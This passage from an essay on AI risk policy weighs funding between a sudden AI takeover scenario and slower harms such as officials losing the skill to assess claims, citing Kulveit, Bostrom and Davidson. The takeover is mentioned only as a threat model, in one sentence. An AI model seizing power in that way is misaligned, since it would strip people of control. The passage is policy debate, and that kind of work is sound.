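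The two views also compete for money and attention. Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems of unequal power bargain with one another, which would help show whether personal delegates could bargain effectively against stronger systems. He says a lack of funding forced the group to cut this work to almost nothing. One group's lack of funding does not prove that funders neglect slow risks. But Bostrom suspected that people overestimate the probability of disasters that make good stories, and suggested giving more weight to boring ones. A sudden takeover makes a better story than benefits staff gradually forgetting how to assess claims, so this bias could lead funders to neglect the slower risk.

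Davidson's case for delay is strongest for research that future AI could do faster and better, such as designing taxes for an economy that does not exist yet, and weakest for work that only people alive today can do. Nobody in 2046 will be able to test how well officials worked without AI in 2026, and a parliament will find it easier to set expiry dates before the services depend on the systems.
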